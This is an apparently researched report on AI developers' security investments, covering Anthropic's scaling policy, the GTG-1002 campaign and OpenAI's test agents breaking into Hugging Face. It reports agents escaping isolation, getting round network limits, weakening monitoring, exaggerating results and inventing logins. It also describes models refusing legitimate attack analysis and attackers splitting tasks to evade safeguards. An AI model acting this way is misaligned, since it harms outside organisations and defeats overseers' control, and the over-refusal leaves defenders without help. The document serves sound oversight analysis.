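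This is a large improvement, and one of the few cases where a developer has published measurements from before and after a change. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and it covers only hidden reasoning. Copiers can still train on ordinary answers, and OpenAI's research leaves some doubt about how much worse off they would be without the hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what a normal user sees. The first usually did better at cybersecurity tasks after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested and fell behind with less, according to OKdiario.

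### Why lost business might bring a faster response

A distilled model can take customers from the company whose model it copied. Many firms already prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The developer bears this loss itself, so it has a reason to spend on prevention even if nobody outside the company complains. By contrast, if a criminal uses a model to hurt a stranger, someone other than the developer bears most of the loss.

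Distillation is also easier to observe than many other threats, because every request passes through the developer's own systems. Staff can estimate the scale of the copying and check whether a new defence reduces it. This makes spending on such defences easier to justify to managers than spending on protection against an intruder who might not exist.

Meta's position suggests that commercial interest affects how seriously a company takes this kind of copying. In August, Mark Zuckerberg defended distillation as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", The Indian Express reports. Meta has given away several of its models, and a company that lets people download its weights has much less to lose from someone copying its answers.

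It is harder to show that commercial loss produced a faster response. OpenAI stopped the July 2026 campaign about four weeks after it began and within days of its peak. After the 2023 intrusion, OpenAI took well over a year to announce that it was expanding limits on employees' access to information. But blocking accounts is much quicker than reorganising access across a company. The broader protection came only with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released almost two years after it had accused DeepSeek.

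The developers mostly give safety as their reason. OpenAI warns that a copied model could help with cyberattacks that the original would have refused, and says that its defences against distillation are now closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot easily separate this motive from the commercial one, because the same defence can serve both. For example, researchers at Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because its safeguards against cyber misuse made the results worse. Anthropic reports that they switched to an older Claude model and one from another American developer because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker.

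## Security raised by capability thresholds, and publicised misuse of Claude

A developer can also promise to strengthen its security before anyone has stolen or misused a model. Anthropic did this in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied protection to what its models could do. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). If such promises work, security investment should rise as models become more capable, even without an incident.

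### How the policy worked

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will apply stronger protection. Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. Each level combines security controls against theft of model weights with safeguards against misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

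| Threshold | What the model could do | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop them | Probably ASL-4 |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

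ASL-3 security was meant to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. ASL-4 security would have protected weights from states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

Anthropic promised to test a model thoroughly if it was much more capable than the last one tested, or after six months of improvements to an existing one. Staff then had to show that the model was well below each capability threshold, and if they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. On paper, uncertain results would therefore lead to more protection.

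Being unprepared for ASL-3 could have been expensive for Anthropic. If a model needed ASL-3 and the company could not provide it, it would first try equally safe temporary measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

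### What ASL-3 added in May 2025

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to CBRN weapons, and the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the CBRN-3 capability threshold. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the protections, but said it wanted to practise using them before they became necessary. It cited no incident as a reason.

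The company described more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wanted access to model weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Company devices ran only approved software. Changes to some sensitive code needed extra reviews, though Claude helped with routine ones so that engineers did not lose much time.

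Anthropic also introduced its first limits on outgoing data. It called them preliminary, but expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that the work required the company to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect other attacks.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic built classifiers that check prompts and answers as customers use the model. It wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, had AI generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They used a "moderate" amount of extra computing power. They also sometimes blocked legitimate requests, so Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting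 methods that reliably get round a model's safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed its security staffing, which is rare. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% that it had expected ASL-3 to require. Without figures for earlier years, outsiders cannot tell whether or by how much the share had risen.

Much of the work began well before May. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 measures that included the classifiers, approved software, a second person's approval for access to weights, and fake weights to trap intruders. It said many of the security measures were already in place. Limits on outgoing data were not on the list, so Anthropic either added them later or chose not to reveal them.

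The published plan makes it more likely that the threshold caused the investment. Anthropic had said what it would build and why at least seven months before it activated the standard. It later said the policy had led it to develop better classifiers. This is the company's opinion of its own policy, but the dates support it.

Anthropic said it still needed to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" in its controls, so some employees or systems were evidently not following all of them.

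### The narrower insider requirement

Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before activating it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, reduced the range of the company's own employees that ASL-3 had to guard against. Earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

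Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. It described the number of employees who might be able to steal a model as relatively small but gave no figure. It called the change a "minor revision".

Anthropic explained that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft of the model's weights. At AI R&D-4, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which they could do without anyone stealing weights.

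The consequences of a theft can be worse than the first argument implies. After somebody posted Meta's LLaMA weights online, anyone could download them, and one dishonest employee could post Claude's too. The exclusion also weakens protection against criminals, whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop, because a criminal group can take over an employee's account and use their access.

The second-person rule still makes theft by an employee harder, but Anthropic removed its obligation to show that its protection against these employees was good enough. It may have been unable to meet the earlier requirement in time, or it may have decided late that the requirement was excessive. No public evidence shows which, but the change is a reason to doubt how firmly a threshold binds a company that can rewrite it.

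Anthropic had dropped another commitment in October 2024, when it removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 standard. It reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Sixteen months later, it accused Chinese companies of copying Claude through distillation. Because the threshold was based on catastrophic harm, it gave Anthropic no reason to prepare for a commercial threat.

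### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The thresholds also did not cover hacking. Version 2.2 listed the ability to carry out cyberattacks as needing further study, but set no capability level at which Anthropic would add protection.

In mid-September 2025, four months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool Claude Code to break into organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

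The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

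Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic closed the accounts it found, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. By the time it published the report, it had also expanded its detection and improved its classifiers for malicious activity. It was still testing a system for earlier detection of attacks run largely by AI.

Anthropic had two months to act before the public knew, so most of these changes responded to the incident itself, not to publicity. They also partly continued earlier work. The 2024 plan already included monitoring for misuse, and Anthropic had built a classifier after an extortion case it disclosed in August 2025. The early-warning system for AI-run attacks seems to be the newest part. Anthropic did not say how many staff or how much computing power any of this took.

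Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler doubted that hackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else could. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, because the true rate was often several per second.

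Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details, which makes a largely autonomous attack less impressive. None of this shows that the campaign did not happen, but outsiders cannot check its size or how much Claude contributed. An AI developer that sells its model to defenders also benefits from a story about powerful AI attackers.

### Version 3.0 of the policy

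On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which kept the existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the pledge to pause if Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic had previously committed on its own to future protection at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most state operations. Williams and Freund explain that this became a recommendation for the whole industry.

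References to cyber operations also disappeared, three months after Anthropic had publicised GTG-1002. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer have expected such attacks to cause a catastrophe. GTG-1002 had not led Anthropic to add a threshold for hacking.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more capable models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. ASL-3 had been possible at "reasonable costs", but the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

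Competition was another reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Williams and Freund accept much of this. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive protection or a pause. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they point out that the footnote about rivals had always made the pledge conditional. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as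 an excuse to weaken their own promises.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. He still preferred that Anthropic change its policy openly rather than silently breach it later or quietly edit it just before a release.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* drew attention to pressure from the US government. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, news broke that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing the company to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. The timing is weak evidence that he caused the change. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about security or pauses, and on 19 February Anthropic had already set at least one of the goals that accompanied the new policy.

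In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that has more effective protection at a similar cost. This promise could spread security improvements between companies without an incident, but only after another company has made them.

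The goals have led to some work. By April Anthropic had launched research projects on unusually strong information security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months before the deadline. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged whether it had met them, and neither achievement raises the security of its weights to SL4.

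Anthropic has also continued to revise the thresholds, changing the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. In November the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The policy therefore still has some effect, though activating part of it could mean more reporting without any extra security.

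### OpenAI's preparations for "High" cyber ability

OpenAI did have a threshold for hacking in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy rates a model "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", if it can develop working attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning for each new model as though it would reach "High", according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

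OpenAI gave rapid improvement in test results as its reason. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

OpenAI listed monitoring, limits on outgoing data, training models to refuse harmful requests, and programmes against disloyal insiders. It did not separate existing measures from new ones, though it clearly had yet to set up an advisory body called the Frontier Risk Council and a scheme to give vetted security professionals access to more capable tools.

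The announcement came about a month after Anthropic publicised GTG-1002, so alarm at a rival's incident may have contributed to it. But the test scores alone are enough to explain it, and OpenAI had already been banning accounts that criminals used to write malware.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Claude Fable 5, from public release because of concerns about cybersecurity. Two weeks later they reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored the model with an additional guardrail. Anthropic acknowledged that the guardrail would block some harmless requests, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, an NPR report.

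The suspension, like a capability threshold, was based on worries about what a model could do. But Anthropic could not avoid the suspension by changing its own policy, as it could with a threshold, and it could not offer the model to the public until the government agreed. That may explain why it added the guardrail so quickly and accepted the inconvenience to customers. But a guardrail is much easier to add than SL4 security, so the two-week response does not mean that government pressure would produce larger investments as quickly.

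Stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in July, Claude Opus and Fable refused to help because they treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, blamed restrictions imposed by the White House, but the Fable agreement cannot fully explain the refusals because Opus refused too.

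### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026. These combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means that Anthropic does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Many businesses want this for privacy, but it makes misuse harder to investigate because staff cannot go back through old conversations.

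The new product's safeguards monitor customers, whereas the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into three companies happened while Anthropic was testing those models. The product looks like part of Anthropic's response to the incidents because Kovacs reported the two together.

The need for the product also predated the incidents, though they may have affected when Anthropic launched it. In May 2025 Anthropic noted that privacy and retention rules limited its monitoring. By 2 April 2026, almost four months before it disclosed the break-ins, it had completed an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

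### Whether thresholds can replace incidents

ASL-3 shows that a developer can invest in security without first suffering a public failure. But it is a single case, from a company that has made safety part of its reputation and that found the cost reasonable. Anthropic narrowed the insider requirement when it was about to apply, and turned its commitment to stronger protection against states into a recommendation when that protection looked too expensive to provide alone.

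Incidents and governments also prompted action on threats that Anthropic's thresholds did not cover. Its policy had no threshold for hacking when GTG-1002 misused Claude, and the guardrail on Fable came from an agreement with the government. Thresholds can lead a company to do security work sooner if it is willing to pay for it, but a voluntary threshold is unlikely to make a developer accept a burden that its rivals avoid.

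## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. They also gained control of some of OpenAI's research computers.

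OpenAI then paused training, moved staff and added controls on a larger scale than in any of the earlier cases. It had at least one reason to act besides the break-in. Less than three weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

### From the first warnings to the September pause

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service. Security staff removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July problem did not know how significant the earlier activity was.

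Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each job before letting it restart. By 28 July, it had shut down and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the attack.

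OpenAI promised a technical report after AI executives demanded more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

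On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back its largest planned training run. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

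OpenAI published its full incident report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the largest run. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold, but that the safeguards were good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

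OpenAI paused work again later that month. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests.

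### Staff, computing power and money

OpenAI's clearest staffing figure is for an internal emergency it called a "code red", when it says more than 250 people from its security, research and product teams searched hundreds of systems for flaws. The work took priority over everything except critical business operations. On the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. OpenAI's AI models wrote all the fixes, so the headcount understates how much work the company could do.

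OpenAI gives no dates for the code red. Its account links to a post called *The Defender's Window*, dated 17 August on OpenAI's *Security* news page, so the account was probably published after that. The sprint itself could have started earlier.

In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, ordered a quarter of the company's production engineers to move to security work, according to an unnamed Reuters source cited by NDTV. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* reports that OpenAI assigned a quarter of its "product engineers" to find and fix flaws with its programming tool Codex. That sounds like the code red, which would therefore date from August.

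The second report makes the one-quarter figure more credible because it draws on an OpenAI post from 2 November rather than on Reuters' source. But "production" and "product" engineers may be different groups, and OpenAI has not said how long the engineers stayed.

OpenAI has disclosed more about computing power. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked, though this share varied widely between jobs. It did not disclose how much activity it was monitoring, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown.

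Investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing power, according to experts who spoke to Fortune. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. The delays may have cost much more than the investigation.

In November OpenAI also raised the rewards it pays outsiders who report flaws, Hale (2026) reported in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. The average reward for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. An exceptional find can now earn $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*.

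The largest published sum is the $1 billion in subsidised AI access that OpenAI is offering over six months to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The subsidy may help them defend against hackers, but it does not improve OpenAI's own security. It may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, because the company is providing its own product.

### The new controls

OpenAI changed its research systems so that a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It put untrusted code in more isolated environments, removed shared services that might have flaws, and reduced the permissions that staff and programs held permanently. It also improved how it collects security logs.

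The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should stop the activity.

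OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rules address the failure in early July, when the leaders in charge did not know how important the team's May observations were.

OpenAI also trained Astra to keep to its assigned task and to refuse harmful hacking requests. When testers tried to get round these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the break-in. At first, OpenAI gave only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The company expected this restriction to block some legitimate security work too (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

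OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the break-in with fake targets. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test around an attack it had just studied, so Astra might still misbehave in ways that the test does not cover.

OpenAI had much of the protection before July. It monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests.

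Months before the break-in, two employees warned executives about monitoring during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no protection in response. They spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

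If the account is accurate, OpenAI knew about the general problem and had tools to reduce it, but did not extend them to these tests until after the break-in. This is strong evidence that the incident changed the company's priorities.

### The break-in, Astra and the outside researchers

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reports. It said the incident had made improving safety and security more urgent, and also pointed to Astra's abilities. OpenAI gave the break-in a larger role in its written accounts. On 18 August it named both the incident and Astra as reasons for its work on safeguards, and on 26 August it said it was strengthening them in response to both.

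A third possible cause is Hacktron AI's intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which Reuters dates to July.

If the break-in caused the changes, they should have started soon after 20 July, fixed the weaknesses that the agents used, and covered every model capable of a similar attack. If Astra caused them, they should have started around 6 August, when OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, and applied mainly to Astra. A response to Hacktron would probably focus on employees' accounts and on the internal systems and code that the researchers reached.

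The earliest measures are the most likely to have been a response to the break-in, because OpenAI took them in July, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. It restricted its research computers and locked away the model responsible.

The two-week pause in training probably also began before that conclusion. OpenAI has not published the dates, but on 18 August it described the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause must have started by about 4 August. The break-in is a simpler explanation for the pause than the Astra evaluations. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to secure its training systems. However, staff may already have seen worrying results from Astra, because the evaluations had been running for a few days before 7 August.

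The scope of the monitoring is also evidence that the break-in prompted it. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI had rated Sol's hacking ability "High", not "Critical", so Astra's threshold cannot explain why the rule covers Sol.

Astra explains the strictest measures better than the break-in does. On 7 August OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. It also paused the Astra work that fell short of its requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (eWeek's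 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Some delay to Astra was therefore likely even without the break-in.

Hacktron's intrusion does little to explain the pauses, because stopping a training run does not protect an employee's account. The intrusion may have contributed to the code red, which covered far more than the research systems where the agents had been running. OpenAI instead attributes the code red to better models, which let it examine its systems more deeply and will soon help attackers do the same. OpenAI told Reuters only that it had taken steps to reduce the risk of attacks like Hacktron's.

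OpenAI was also tightening some controls before it disclosed the break-in. In a post dated 20 July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it said it had suspended internal access to another model, designed for long tasks, after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. It said it then created new tests and added monitoring. OpenAI did this without a public scandal, though the suspension affected one model in limited use and was much less disruptive than the later pauses.

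The break-in and the threshold were also partly connected causes. Some AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached "Critical" ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack, but after weaker models had broken into another company, staff had good reason to take Astra's test results seriously. The incident may have led OpenAI to apply its threshold more cautiously.

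The break-in best explains the first restrictions, the two-week pause and the wider monitoring, while Astra best explains the extra rules for that model. Either could explain why OpenAI held its largest run until 28 August.

The effect of publicity is much harder to separate from the effect of the incident itself than it was after the 2023 intrusion, when OpenAI had more than a year to respond before the public found out. This time, Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered its own role, which OpenAI disclosed a day later. The break-in was also far more serious than the problems raised in the private warnings of May and early July, so OpenAI's far larger response to it may not be due to publicity. State, local and federal officials, including the White House, also began to scrutinise OpenAI after the break-in, which they might not have done if it had stayed secret.

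### Protection for outsiders and protection against thieves

The break-in was mainly a failure to protect other companies from OpenAI's models, but some of the measures that followed also help prevent theft.

| Measure | Protects outsiders from the models | Protects the models from thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | Yes | Partly, because an intruder who takes over a test can reach less |
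| Limits on internet access from research systems | Yes | Yes, because it is harder to send weights out |
| Fewer permanent permissions and better logs | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted weights and tighter access to them | A little, because fewer people can run the model | Yes |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Yes | Only if the thief works through a model that OpenAI monitors |
| Training models to refuse or stop | Yes | No |
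| Code red | Partly | Yes |

The agents behaved much like human intruders. They used stolen login details, moved between systems and took over computers inside OpenAI. Closing those routes therefore also makes it harder for a person to reach the model weights.

On 7 August, OpenAI listed stronger protection and encryption for model weights among its measures for more capable models, and on 26 August it said that it was further controlling access to the weights. It gave far less detail about this than about monitoring, and did not say how many employees could still reach the weights or whether it had changed any hardware. It is therefore impossible to tell how much closer the measures brought OpenAI to stopping a state from stealing the weights.

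The code red is the clearest investment in protection against theft and unauthorised access. The pauses are harder to classify because OpenAI used them both to secure its research systems, which helps against thieves, and to study and correct the models' behaviour, which does not.

### Whether the changes are lasting

Some of the largest disruptions to OpenAI's work were temporary. It restarted its biggest training run less than six weeks after disclosing the break-in, though on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It had put its new requirements in place before the restart, so work did not resume under the old arrangements.

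OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to include the new safeguards. eWeek suggested that the bigger test would be whether the revision made the emergency measures permanent. A company can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but outsiders can check a written rule more easily than an unwritten practice.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, says the change raised concerns about weaker oversight. OpenAI may have wanted the work to happen closer to the teams that build the models. However, staff and budget are harder to count when the work is spread across groups, so outsiders may find it harder to notice future cuts.

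In September, OpenAI paused costly work for a second time, which suggests that its priorities had changed for longer than a few weeks. But its new controls had failed to keep an agent off the internet. KultureGeek also reports that OpenAI's agents had recently weakened some monitoring during internal tests, though it gives no details.

To continue some of the work from the code red, OpenAI is building a "Defense Factory", in which AI agents continually look for flaws, check whether they are real and prepare fixes for people to review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems also sort almost all of the company's security alerts before human analysts see them. Automation may help the changes last, because the searches can continue after the engineers return to other work.

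On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another security sprint, this time with the security firm Cathedral Systems. Reuters had already asked OpenAI for comment on employees' complaints about its security. The planned article may have affected the timing of the announcement, but the partnership was probably in preparation before Reuters asked. ITPro had reported in December 2025 that OpenAI planned to hire outside testers.

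A second sprint shows that OpenAI was still giving security extra attention more than three months after the break-in. It also suggests that the first sprint had ended. OpenAI has not said how many of the first sprint's 250 participants still work on security.

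## How rival developers responded to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 gave other frontier developers a reason to check their own hacking tests. By late September the public knew that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also broken into outside companies. All of these break-ins happened during tests that involved Irregular, a firm that assesses AI models for their developers.

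A peer effect occurs when an incident at one company changes the behaviour of another. If peer effects are strong, one public failure could improve security at several companies.

### Anthropic's search of its test records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records for tests in which Claude could have reached the internet when it was supposed to be cut off. It found suspicious cases and stopped all its cyber evaluations, which test a model's hacking ability, the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular and the affected organisations about them on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

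In each test, Claude had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

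OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic said it did, the dates fit, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI revealed that the attack came from a developer's own test.

Anthropic's search is also the clearest sign so far that publicity itself can change what a developer does. OpenAI would have had reasons to respond to its break-in even if nobody else had found out. But Anthropic knew of no break-in of its own on 21 July, though the evidence was in its records, much as the evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads had been in Google's logs. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," Gregory Allen, a former US defence official who worked on AI, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg.

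Members of Congress wanted to know how long the failures would otherwise have stayed hidden. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest break-in, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. The company's answers to him did not suggest that its own systems would ever have caught it. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents.

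In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An AI agent had done the first search and missed some of the relevant records. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering records for an independent review by METR, which had also investigated OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

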